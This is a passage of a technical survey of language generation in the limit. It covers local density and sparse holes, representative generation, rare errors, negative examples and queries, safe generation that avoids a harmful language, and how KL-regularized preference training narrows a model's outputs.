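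Kleinberg and Wei call such regions "sparse holes" and treat them as a local form of mode collapse. They have in mind the way language models represent texts as points in space, with similar texts close together. A hole would then be a topic or style that the generator neglects. To detect holes, they use the density inside regions, called lower Banach density:

$$\delta(O,K) = \liminf_{|K\cap R|\to\infty} \frac{|O\cap K\cap R|}{|K\cap R|},$$

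where O is the set of strings from K that the generator ever outputs, and R can be any interval in one dimension, or any box with sides parallel to the axes in higher dimensions. Good coverage elsewhere can't compensate for a hole.

For some countable lists of candidate languages, this local density is zero for every generator that is eventually valid. The adversary tries to claim every string in a long interval, one at a time. If the generator blocks it by claiming a string further along, the adversary switches to another candidate that lets it continue. The generator can't block forever, because the candidates would then converge on a language that excludes its blocking outputs, and the generator would have made infinitely many errors. So the adversary eventually completes the interval and starts on a longer one.

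The local guarantee returns to 1/2 when the list has finite Cantor–Bendixson rank. We can compute the rank in rounds, each of which deletes every language that has one of Angluin's tell-tales relative to the languages still on the list. The rank is finite if finitely many rounds delete every language. On the integer list, the first round deletes every Lᵢ and leaves only ℤ. ℤ then has a tell-tale because no smaller candidates remain, so the second round deletes it and the rank is 2. A generator can therefore avoid holes on this list. Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm does so by reserving strings close to each string the adversary shows and choosing its outputs from the reserved strings.

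*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, a follow-up by Kleinberg and Wei, determined the best possible local density for every target in one dimension, whatever the rank. The calculation uses chains of ever smaller candidates,

$$K = L_0 \supsetneq L_1 \supsetneq \dots \supsetneq L_r.$$

The adversary can begin by showing only strings from the smallest language, which forces a valid generator to stay inside it, and then work back up to K. At each stage, the generator can safely output strings from a new layer, but only after the adversary has shown the first string in that layer. If an interval contains m strings from a layer, the generator is guaranteed at most m/2 of them, rounded down.

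In an interval of twelve strings, the generator can get six if all twelve are in one layer or if there are six layers of two. It gets only four with four layers of three, and none with twelve layers of one. The number therefore depends on how the layers divide the interval, and a long chain need not reduce it. The best local density can take any value from 0 to 1/2, depending on the list and the target. In one dimension, a single generator can achieve the best value for every target.

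### When no generator is best for every target

In two or more dimensions, the shape of the regions also causes problems. Kleinberg and Wei constructed a language for which the adversary can force local density to zero even when that language is the only candidate, because some huge boxes contain very few strings of K. They therefore also defined a filtered density that ignores boxes with too few strings for their volume.

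Even with that filter, a generator may have to favour some targets over others. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* constructs a list with one special language, K₀. One valid generator guarantees a local density of 1/4 if K₀ is the target, and another guarantees 1/2 for every other target. But if a single valid generator guarantees x for K₀ and y for each of the others, then

$$x + y \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

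A generator that gives K₀ its full 1/4 can guarantee at most 1/4 for the other languages, and giving those languages their full 1/2 leaves no guarantee for K₀. Roughly, the strings can be pictured as divided into squares of four. Each square provides at most one useful output, which can help cover either a wide horizontal box or a tall vertical one, but not both. The generator has to choose between them before the examples reveal which language is K.

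This conflict doesn't arise on every list. If every candidate has finite rank and we ignore the nearly empty boxes, one generator can come as close as we like to 1/2 for all of them. The list that produces the conflict was built to do so, so it shows that conflicts between targets can be unavoidable, but not how common they are.

### Matching the proportions of groups

All these densities count a string once, whether the generator outputs it constantly or only once. Peale, Raman and Reingold (2025), in *Representative Language Generation*, measure breadth by probability instead. At each step t, the generator produces a probability distribution μₜ over strings. For every group A in a collection chosen in advance, it must satisfy

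$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu_t}[x\in A] \;\approx\; \frac{\text{number of distinct examples so far that belong to } A}{\text{number of distinct examples so far}}.$$

If a third of the answers about mice in the training data concern traps, the generator must give about a third of its probability to answers about traps. It must get these proportions right at every step because it can check them against the examples. It has no way of checking validity, so it only has to give all its probability to valid, unseen strings eventually.

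This requirement is weaker than full coverage in one respect, because the generator needn't cover everything within a group. For example, every answer about traps could recommend the same kind of trap. It is stronger in another, because a generator that covered all of K would still fail if it gave a thousand answers about traps for every one about food.

Peale and colleagues proved that representative generation is possible on every countable list if there are finitely many groups and they don't overlap. The result extends to infinitely many groups, even overlapping ones, under an additional condition, and they give an example where the condition fails and representative generation is impossible. On some lists, a fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee valid output, but no fixed number is enough if the generator must also match the proportions of just two groups. No general procedure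 can achieve representative generation using only finitely many checks per step of whether a given string belongs to a given language or group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm achieves validity using only such checks on languages, so validity alone is easier to compute.

### Errors that become ever rarer

All the generators so far eventually stop making errors. In 2026, several research groups relaxed this requirement and limited only how often errors occur. A generator that makes an error on turns 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on never stops making them, but it makes only 19 in its first million outputs. On a countable list where the adversary eventually shows all of K, allowing such errors can't raise the guaranteed density above 1/2, because that limit applies even to a generator that knows K. It can help in other ways, such as speed.

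A generator with a lower density of 1/2 can still take arbitrarily long to output an important string. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) added deadlines in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*. The generator gets credit for the ith string of K only if it outputs that string by turn D(i). They found a list on which every eventually valid generator has a timely density of zero, however generous the deadlines.

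One list with this property includes the set of all natural numbers and a series of smaller candidates. The nth smaller candidate contains the numbers from 0 to n, along with every number from 3ⁱ to 3ⁱ + n for each positive i. Each makes up a vanishing share of the natural numbers. The adversary shows only numbers from the first smaller candidate until the generator stops outputting anything else, which a valid generator must do in case that candidate is K. The adversary then waits until the deadlines for a huge block of natural numbers have passed, moves on to the next candidate, and does the same on a larger scale. The generator can still output the missed numbers later, but they no longer count toward its coverage.

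If errors may continue at a rate that falls to zero, a generator can achieve a timely density of 1/2 for any deadline that grows faster than i itself, such as i². Deadlines proportional to i remain impossible. Ganju and colleagues also found how quickly the errors can die out. Let D⁻¹(t) be the position of the first string whose deadline hasn't passed before turn t. If the error rate falls faster than

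$$\frac{D^{-1}(t)}{t},$$

the guaranteed timely density is zero, whereas any rate that falls more slowly than this is enough for 1/2. With D(i) = i², the threshold is about 1/√t, or 0.1% after a million turns. More generous deadlines let the errors die out faster.

### Recovering strings that the adversary withholds

Rare errors can also recover strings that the adversary never shows. The generator in Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, usually plays safe, but on rare exploration turns it outputs the next unseen string from a list of all possible strings, valid or not. It therefore eventually outputs every string of K that the adversary withholds. If the adversary shows strings with lower density α and upper density β, the generator's density is at least

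$$\max\left(1-\beta,\ \frac{\alpha}{3}\right),$$

and its share of errors falls to zero. The table compares this with the best guarantee for an eventually valid generator when α and β are equal.

| Share of K that the adversary shows | Guarantee without endless errors | Guarantee with exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 90% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 27% |
| 100% | 50% | 33% |

Exploration gives the better guarantee when the adversary shows less than two-thirds of K, and playing safe gives the better one above that. No finite number of examples determines how much of K the adversary will eventually show, so the generator's examples can't establish which case applies.

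Exploration is also extremely slow. If it happens only on turns 2, 4, 8 and so on, the hundredth exploratory output comes on turn 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, so nobody would ever see most of the gain in density.

Strauss and colleagues also relaxed the rule against repeating the adversary's strings. If the generator may repeat them in any fixed share of its outputs, even 1%, it can cover all of K while its share of errors falls to zero. If the adversary eventually shows all of K, the generator can do this with only finitely many errors. The limit of 1/2 therefore comes from the rule against repetition, not from a conflict between breadth and validity.

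### Where errors help with validity but not breadth

Every countable collection has a generator that eventually stops making errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies uncountable collections, which have too many candidates to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. On some of these, no generator can stop making errors, but one can reduce its error rate to zero in the limit. On others, the error rate must stay above zero. For any rate above zero, such as 5%, there is a collection on which a generator can hold its errors to that rate but no lower. For any such rate and any density from 0 to 1/2, there is also a collection with that minimum error rate on which no generator can guarantee a higher density, however many errors it makes.

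Allowing errors doesn't always increase coverage. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a collection on which a generator can become completely valid, but no generator can guarantee an upper density above zero, even if it is always allowed to make errors. The validity requirement therefore can't be what limits breadth on this collection.

An error rate that falls to zero in the limit may still be high for a very long time. Li, Raman and Tewari (2026), in *No-Regret Language Generation*, therefore require a single limit on errors in the first T turns that holds for every target consistent with the examples and grows more slowly than T. In their example, strings are arranged in blocks of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the target K may exclude at most one string from each block. No generator can guarantee that its errors will ever stop, because each new block may contain another invalid string. But the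 first 1,000 blocks contain 500,500 strings, of which at most 1,000 are invalid, so errors are rare for any generator that works through the blocks in order.

The opposite can happen on a list where eventual validity is possible. Suppose each candidate contains all strings except some finite set. This list is countable, so a generator can eventually stop making errors. But for any T, some target excludes every string the generator outputs in its first T turns. The generator's first million outputs could therefore all be invalid, and it would still meet Kleinberg and Mullainathan's definition of success.

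## What examples of bad outputs add

In all of these games, the generator learns only from valid strings. Developers also have examples of what a model should not produce, such as answers that annotators rejected. Invalid examples can make exact breadth possible on lists where valid examples alone cannot, but how much they help depends on which strings are labeled.

### When every string gets a label

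In another version of Gold's game, the adversary goes through every possible string, including those outside K, and labels each one valid or invalid. An algorithm can then identify K from any countable list of candidate languages by naming the first one that agrees with all the labels so far, as in the proof of the theorem on exact breadth. A generator that gives some probability to every new string in the named language therefore has exact breadth.

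Suppose the list is ℤ, L₀, L₁, L₂, …, where Lᵢ starts at −i, and K is L₅. The algorithm first names ℤ, which no valid example can contradict. The first number labeled invalid rules out ℤ, whether that number is −6 or −1,000. The algorithm then names the first Lᵢ that contains all the valid examples, which is L₅ once −5 has appeared. If K is ℤ, no number is ever labeled invalid, and the algorithm correctly keeps naming ℤ.

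A single invalid example is enough here because ℤ is the only candidate without a tell-tale. Other lists of candidates require particular invalid examples. If the candidates are ℤ and every set that lacks exactly one integer, and K lacks only 5, the algorithm needs the label on 5 to rule out ℤ, because every other integer would be labeled "valid".

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that labels also make learning fast. If labelled examples are drawn at random from all possible strings, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples n, as e⁻ⁿ, on every countable list, even for a generator with exact breadth. They take this as theoretical evidence for post-training on human feedback. They suggest that the negative examples in such feedback can be crucial for reducing hallucination while limiting mode collapse.

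### How human feedback differs

The theorem requires every string to get a correct label eventually, but annotators can label only a tiny share of possible answers. In preference training, they mostly judge answers that the model has just produced, so they will almost never label an answer that the model is very unlikely to give.

Labels on a cautious generator's own outputs may contain no information. Suppose a generator only outputs numbers above the smallest one it has seen. Each output belongs to every candidate that fits the examples, so annotators will approve all of them, and their approval can't distinguish L₅ from ℤ. Annotators can label −6 as valid or invalid only if the generator outputs it. A developer can allow such risky outputs during training, when no user will see them, but only if the model still produces them often enough for someone to grade them.

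Some labels are also wrong. L₅ and L₆ differ only on −6. If K is L₆ and an annotator labels −6 invalid, all the labels fit L₅, and the generator will lose breadth by leaving out −6 forever. If K is L₅ and the annotator labels −6 valid, the generator will lose validity by including −6 forever. Correct labels on other numbers can't fix either mistake.

Wrong examples can do more damage than this. In *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2026), who allow uncountable collections, describe a collection on which a generator can eventually become valid, but not if the adversary adds even one invalid string to the examples. Wrong examples do much less damage when the list of candidates is finite. In *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) give upper bounds on how many examples a generator needs before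 it stops making errors. If at most k examples are wrong, the bound rises by k for each candidate on the list, so 100 wrong examples and ten candidates add 1,000.

### Asking a limited number of questions

Charikar and Pabbaraju modelled feedback as questions, with RLHF in mind. At each step, the generator may ask whether a string of its choice belongs to K, and it gets a truthful answer. Asking about an invalid string doesn't count as an error. Bai and colleagues showed that an algorithm that can ask these questions can identify K on any countable list by asking about every possible string in order. This gives it the complete set of labels, so it can achieve exact breadth as before.

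A fixed number of questions adds nothing to what a generator can eventually achieve. Bai and colleagues proved that if one generator can become valid with at most a thousand questions, another can do so with none. The second generator reruns the first from the beginning at every step and answers its questions itself. It answers "yes" if the string has already appeared among the examples and "no" otherwise. Some answers will be wrong at first, but every string of K eventually appears, which turns a mistaken "no" into a "yes". A changed answer may lead the first generator to ask different questions later. But a fixed limit on questions allows only finitely many patterns of answers, and the reruns never return to an earlier pattern. The answers therefore eventually stop changing, and by then they are all correct.

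This argument does not depend on what the first generator outputs, so it also covers identification and exact breadth. Even a million questions cannot make either possible on a non-identifiable list. On the integer list, for example, a generator might ask about −1,000,000. A "no" would rule out ℤ, but a "yes" would leave ℤ and infinitely many of the Lᵢ possible.

With unlimited questions, a generator can sometimes become valid where examples alone are not enough. Bai and colleagues consider an uncountable collection of two kinds of language: sets that contain every integer up to 0, and sets that contain every integer from some point upwards. Either kind may contain any other integers. No generator can become valid on this collection from examples alone. A generator that can ask questions can work downwards through −1, −2, −3 and so on, asking whether each number is in K before using it. If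 it gets a "no", K must contain every integer from some point upwards, so the generator switches to ever larger numbers and makes only finitely many errors. Until then it can't safely stop asking, because the first "no" may come arbitrarily late.

A limited number of questions can still save a lot of time. When the list of candidate languages is finite, a generator can identify the right one without questions, but it can speed this up by picking two remaining candidates and asking about a string that belongs to only one of them. Either answer rules out at least one candidate. Butoi and Cotterell calculate the savings for several kinds of language, including those that a simple machine can recognise without ever returning to a state it has left. For ten such candidates, with a two-letter alphabet and at most five states per machine, their upper limit is 2⁴¹ examples, or about 2.2 trillion.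 Five questions reduce it to 2²¹, or about 2.1 million.

Butoi and Cotterell show that the even faster approach of removing half the candidates with each question isn't always possible. Suppose the alphabet has ten letters and there are ten candidates, where the ith candidate contains every string in which each letter except the ith occurs exactly once. The 3,628,800 strings that use all ten letters once belong to every candidate, and any other string belongs to at most one. Each "no" therefore removes at most one candidate. After eight questions, two candidates may remain, and the adversary may already have shown every string they share, so the generator could still make an error after more than 3.6 million examples.

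These savings require truthful answers and a short list of candidates. Butoi and Cotterell suggest applying their results in settings where a program checks outputs against a fixed format or grammar. Those settings are very different from ones where an annotator judges whether advice is harmful.

### A separate language of harmful strings

Safety training often relies on examples of harm in particular, rather than on labels for everything outside the target. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, model this with two unknown languages. The adversary chooses a true language K from one list and a harmful language H from another. It then shows strings from both, labelled by the language they come from, and must eventually show every string of each. The generator has to produce new strings from K ∖ H, the part of K outside H. If Sₜ is the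 set of strings shown so far, its output aₜ must eventually satisfy

$$
a_t \in
\begin{cases}
(K\setminus H)\setminus S_t & \text{if } K\setminus H \text{ is infinite},\\
\{\bot\} & \text{if } K\setminus H \text{ is finite or empty},
\end{cases}
$$

where ⊥ is a special symbol for "no output". A finite safe language counts as too small because the adversary can use up all its strings.

In this model, K may contain harmful strings, so the target language in the usual sense is K ∖ H. For the question about mice, K might contain every answer that would get rid of them, and H every answer that would endanger someone. The answer "leave out a saucer of poison" is in both sets. The adversary must eventually show such an answer under both labels, but it can delay the harmful label arbitrarily long.

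Appearing among the examples from K therefore no longer proves that a string is acceptable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm fails here because it discards any candidate language that lacks one of the examples. If it treated examples from K as examples of the safe language, it would discard the correct candidate as soon as the saucer of poison appeared.

Identifying the safe language is also impossible in general. Anastasopoulos and colleagues attribute this to strings that belong to neither K nor H and so never get a label. On the integer list, suppose H is a fixed set of harmful strings that aren't numbers. If K is L₅, then −6 is in neither language. The harmful examples give no information about −6, so the algorithm faces Gold's original problem.

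But their own proof works without any such strings. In it, K contains every integer, and H contains 0, all the positive even numbers, and either the negative integers down to some −a or all of them. At first, the adversary labels no negative number harmful. Once the algorithm names the safe language that fits, the adversary labels −1 harmful, waits for the algorithm to name the new safe language, labels −2 harmful, and so on. If this never ends, every negative integer is harmful and the algorithm has been wrong infinitely often. The adversary eventually labels every harmful string but never confirms that a string is safe, so the algorithm can't distinguish a safe −6 from one that hasn't yet been labelled harmful.

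### Is safe generation as hard as identification?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result raises the hope that generating safe strings might be possible even though identifying the safe language is not. Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that it isn't, because an algorithm that solved every safe generation problem could also identify languages from valid examples alone. Their procedure takes these steps after t examples:

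1. Take the first t candidates and discard any that lack one of the examples.
2. For each pair of remaining candidates M and N that needs comparing, set up an artificial problem with M as the true language and N as the harmful one, and run the safe generator on it.
3. If the output belongs to M but not N, then M is not contained in N. Otherwise, treat M as contained in N.
4. Put smaller languages before the larger ones that contain them, and name the first language in this order.

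No output is safe if L₅ is the true language and ℤ is the harmful one, but −6 is safe if ℤ is the true language and L₅ is the harmful one. The procedure therefore puts L₅ before ℤ, and it eventually names L₅ if K is L₅.

But if K is ℤ, the procedure fails. Suppose the adversary shows 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. At every later step, some Lᵢ still fits all the examples and comes before ℤ, so the procedure never names ℤ. The proof assumes that the examples will have ruled out all the smaller candidates by some point, but there may be no such point if there are infinitely many smaller candidates. It also assumes that the safe generator becomes reliable on all pairs at the same time, but the definition allows a different time for each pair. On the integer list, we can tell which candidates contain which without a safe generator, but identification is still impossible.

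The conclusion that no algorithm can solve every safe generation problem is still correct, and a direct argument proves it. Suppose the generator is told that K is ℤ and that H is either ℤ or one of the Lᵢ. Every number below −5 is safe if H is L₅, for example, but nothing is safe if H is ℤ. Alongside its examples of K, the adversary labels 0, 1, 2 and so on as harmful until the generator outputs a negative number, which it must do in case H is L₀. The adversary then labels −1 as harmful and continues with larger numbers until the generator outputs a number below −1, and it repeats this for each Lᵢ in turn. If the generator never outputs a low enough number at some stage, it fails for that Lᵢ. Otherwise, the adversary eventually labels every integer as harmful, so H is ℤ, and the generator has produced harmful strings infinitely often when it should have settled on "no output".

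The same argument works for any list that fails the weak Angluin condition, such as the regular languages. In that case, K is a language for which the condition fails, and H is either K or a smaller candidate inside it.

### Avoiding harm and knowing when to stop

In the direct argument, H is easy to avoid if it is any of the Lᵢ, because a generator that always outputs a new number below every harmful example will eventually be safe. This generator fails only if H is ℤ, because no output is then safe and it never stops. If any output were allowed when nothing is safe, it would succeed in every case.

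That holds more generally when the generator knows K and the list of candidates for H is countable, ignoring limits on computation. The generator can use the first candidate that contains all the harmful examples and leaves infinitely many strings of K safe. If the true H also leaves infinitely many safe, the generator eventually settles on a candidate that contains all of H, and every new string of K outside that candidate is safe. So when K is known, the only difficulty is recognising that too few safe strings exist.

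When both languages are unknown, avoiding H can be impossible too. Suppose H always includes the same infinite set of harmful strings that aren't numbers. For each positive integer n, there is a case where K contains every negative integer and the integers from 1 to n, and H also contains −1 to −n. Once the adversary has shown 1 to n, the only new safe strings in that case are the integers below −n. In another case, K contains every integer except 0 and H also contains every negative integer, so only positive integers are safe.

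The adversary plays case 1 until the generator outputs a number below −1, then case 2 until it outputs a number below −2, and so on. If the generator ever stops outputting such numbers, it fails in the current case. If it continues forever, it ends up in the further case, where all those negative numbers are harmful. Every case has infinitely many safe strings, so the failure does not depend on the "no output" symbol.

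Safe generation is possible under any of the following conditions, which Anastasopoulos and colleagues identify:

- **K and H share only finitely many strings.** The adversary eventually shows all the shared strings, and any new string from K is then safe. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can therefore generate from K as usual.
- **Every possible pairing of K and H leaves infinitely many safe strings.** The generator can combine a cautiously small guess at K with a cautiously large guess at H, and it will always have something left to output.
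- **Both lists are identifiable, and the generator can look up whether a given pair leaves enough safe strings.** Neither part is enough alone. No general procedure can work out from descriptions of two languages whether one contains the other, and a generator that can look this up may still be unable to tell which languages it faces.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that safe generation is achievable when harm is defined narrowly but can become intractable when it is defined too broadly. The condition on shared strings supports this, but few real policies would meet that condition, since anyone can reword the advice about the saucer of poison in endless ways.

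The condition on pairings is easier to meet if K includes refusals. There are infinitely many ways to word "I can't help with that". If K contains them all and no candidate for H contains any, every pairing leaves infinitely many safe strings, and a generator can succeed by refusing everything. If K doesn't include refusals, a generator that always gives "no output" is equally harmless, but it fails whenever infinitely many safe answers exist, much as a chatbot does when it over-refuses. The impossibility results therefore rule out a generator that can always avoid harm and still answer whenever enough safe answers exist, but they don't make harmful output unavoidable.

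Caution also reduces breadth. Suppose K is ℤ and the candidates for H are L₀ to L₁₀. A generator that always assumes the largest H will output only numbers below −10. If H is actually L₀, the numbers from −1 to −10 are safe, but no harmful example will contradict the generator's assumption, because harmful examples only show which outputs to exclude.

Labels on safe strings can provide the missing correction. In the direct argument, H is ℤ or one of the Lᵢ. If the adversary also had to label every safe string as safe, the first such label, on any number, would rule out ℤ, just as one invalid label did when the generator was learning K. The generator could give "no output" until that label appeared and then output numbers below the smallest harmful example. Partial negative examples are therefore most useful alongside explicit approval of acceptable answers, including answers that resemble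 harmful ones and that the model rarely gives.

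## How preference training shifts probability among outputs

Preference training gives every output y a reward r(y) and shifts probability towards outputs with higher rewards. The generators in the theorems instead use labels to rule out candidate languages. Because preference training never identifies a set of valid outputs, its effect on breadth depends on how much it changes the probabilities.

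### Reward against closeness to the base model

A model trained on reward alone could drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers usually discourage this by penalising distance from the base model. (The starting point is often a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, but the mathematics is the same.) The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

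where π₀ gives the base model's probabilities and π the new ones. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Training then tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

A larger inverse temperature β gives reward more weight. Many papers use β for the penalty coefficient instead, so their β = 0.01 corresponds to β = 100 here.

We can find the best π by writing both terms as one sum:

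$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}.$$

The denominator becomes a probability distribution if we divide it by its total, Z:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}.$$

The objective then equals (log Z − KL(π‖π*))/β. Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL term is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. It multiplies each base probability by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to sum to one.

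If rewards are finite, that multiplier is never zero. An output therefore has positive probability under π* exactly when it had positive probability under π₀, so training removes neither valid nor invalid outputs from the support. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) describes how to approximate the same distribution without training, by drawing N answers from the base model and picking one at random with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). As N grows, the distribution of the chosen answer approaches π*. Because this method only selects among the base model's answers, it can make some of them much rarer but can't add new ones.

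In practice, training stops short of the optimum, but it still leaves every output possible, because a standard language model's final step gives every token a probability above zero.

### Four possible answers

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. A, B and C are valid, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. D is invalid and has a reward of −1. The table shows the optimum for several values of β, where β = 0 is the base model. The effective number of answers is the exponential of the entropy, so it equals k when k answers are equally likely.

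| β | A | B | C | D | Effective number, all answers | Effective number, valid answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 25% | 20% | 25% | 3.96 | 2.96 |
| 1 | 41% | 31% | 23% | 4.7% | 3.35 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 50% | 31% | 18% | 0.1% | 2.79 | 2.77 |
| 10 | 72% | 22% | 6% | about 1 in a billion | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 0.004% | about 1 in a billion | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

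At β = 10, the effective number of answers has fallen from 3.96 to 2.11. Deleting D and keeping the other answers in the same proportions would have lowered it only to 2.96. Validity requires only that first drop, and the rest comes from reward differences among the valid answers.

As β rises, most of the gain in validity comes before most of the loss in breadth. By β = 3, D makes up only one answer in a thousand, while the valid answers have lost little of their variety. This is because A's reward is 2 higher than D's but only 0.1 higher than B's. If the reward model scored a valid but dull answer almost as low as a harmful one, no value of β would raise validity this much with so little loss of breadth.

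### How sampling can remove answers

Developers can change the probabilities again when they sample from the model. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p, and discards the rest. Suppose each of the four answers is a single token and p = 0.9. For the base model, the three most likely answers total only 80%, so the sampler keeps all four. After training with β = 10, A and B total 94%, so the sampler discards C and D, and the system that users see can no longer produce C, even though C is valid.

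With p = 0.99, the sampler would keep C and discard only D, as a perfect filter would. Another rule, min-p, discards tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. If that fraction is one tenth, min-p discards C, whose probability is 9% of A's. These rules apply at every step of a longer answer, so a single unlikely token can rule out the whole answer.

### Majorities become near-certainties

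The standard model of annotators' comparisons, called Bradley–Terry, assumes that if a share p of them prefer y to y′, the difference in reward is log(p/(1 − p)). Putting this into the optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta}.$$

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses this result to explain why preference training narrows a model's answers. If the base model gives two answers equal probability and 80% of annotators prefer one of them, a model trained with β = 10 gives the preferred answer about 99.9999% of the time. The paper reports that developers typically use β values between 10 and 100. At β = 100, even a 52–48 split among annotators leads the model to give the preferred answer 99.97% of the time, and training preserves the base model's proportions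 only if annotators are evenly split.

Whether this is a fault depends on why annotators disagree. If they hold different opinions about how to reduce income inequality, a model that nearly always gives the majority's answer leaves out the views of a large minority. But if some annotators clicked carelessly, amplification works like a majority vote and removes the noise. Annotators disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, and much of that disagreement may be noise.

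The proposed remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into a part that rewards high entropy and a part that rewards answers the base model finds likely. Standard training weights the two equally, while Soft Preference Learning gives entropy more weight. This in effect raises every answer's probability to a power below one, then rescales the results so they sum to one. With a power of one half, the three most likely answers at β = 10 go from 72%, 22% and 6% to 54%, 30% and 16%. The fourth, D, rises to only about 0.002%.

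Soft Preference Learning acts on whole answers and keeps them in the same order of likelihood. Ordinary temperature, the setting developers use to make sampling more random, does something similar to each token separately. This is riskier in long answers because the chance of an error grows with each token. A 1% chance of a stray token at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one over 100 tokens.

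Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with this method and with DPO. They paired three measures of diversity with three of quality, and their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with raised temperature in all nine pairings. In six of them, it also beat every sampling rule they tried, including top-p and min-p. On hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, it solved 10% more than DPO, but DPO did better on easy and medium problems, so variety was useful mainly when the most likely approach failed.

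### What a KL penalty protects

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for lost diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues go further in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026). They argue that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. If two answers are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely at β = 1,000, a value they describe as common.

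GX-Chen and colleagues also consider valid answers with equal rewards, as when a program marks solutions right or wrong. The optimum then keeps the base model's proportions at every β, so a valid answer that was a thousand times rarer than another stays a thousand times rarer. They count this as collapse because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. But the base model was already this narrow, so training hasn't caused any loss of breadth here.

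Other researchers see the KL penalty as protection against collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, point out that the optimum gives every action some probability if the base model does. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on image generation, describes the penalty as a limit on how far entropy can fall. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs and found that a strong KL penalty helped prevent the loss of diversity they saw without one.

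Juneja and colleagues are right about support, and GX-Chen and colleagues are also right that nearly all the probability can end up on one answer. A KL penalty preserves more diversity than no penalty, but the tuned model can still have a much narrower range of outputs than the base model, because the penalty for dropping a valid answer is finite.

In the four-answer example, suppose a model has already dropped D. Giving only A would then raise its average reward by about 0.09 and its penalty by about 0.92/β. At β = 10 the two nearly cancel out, but at β = 100 the extra penalty is only about a tenth of the gain, too weak to do much to stop the model from dropping B and C.

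The penalty does no harm to valid answers if they all have the same reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studies a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. If the base model is valid with probability v, the optimum is valid with probability

$$\frac{v\,e^{\beta}}{1-v+v\,e^{\beta}}.$$

With v = 75%, as in the example, β ≈ 3.5 is enough for 99% validity, and A, B and C keep their proportions. As β grows, the optimum approaches the base model with its invalid outputs filtered out. So the optimum doesn't require a trade-off between validity and breadth.

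### Collapse on the way to the optimum

Training doesn't always reach that optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. They tried several strengths of KL penalty, and in all but one run of ordinary training the model ended up outputting only one of the numbers, usually 1, which was already more likely under the base model. Since the rewards were equal, the optimum would have kept the base model's proportions. Runs that settled on 2 even reversed which number was more likely, so something other than the optimum must have caused the collapse.

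Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They consider a model that maximises average reward by plain gradient ascent, repeatedly making the small change that raises the average fastest. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i, and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

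The model learns only from answers it samples, so each answer is updated in proportion to its probability. When two answers are equally good, the more common one therefore gains probability faster.

Suppose a model gives two valid answers with probabilities of 45% and 30%, and an invalid answer with probability 25%. Each valid answer earns a reward of 1, and the invalid one earns 0. The equation implies that when training has reduced the invalid answer to 0.1%, the split between the valid answers will have gone from 60–40 to about 89–11. This change in the split does not raise the average reward, because both valid answers earn the same reward.

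Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call collapse inevitable under this objective, whatever the algorithm or regularization. If all the answers have equal rewards, every aᵢ is zero and the probabilities don't change. The natural gradient, a different update rule, would leave the ratio between equally rewarded answers unchanged. A KL penalty changes the objective and gives it a single optimum with full support. Sinha and colleagues accept that the penalty opposes collapse but say it needs careful tuning. Their result explains why training can lose breadth before the penalty restores it, or when developers leave the penalty out.

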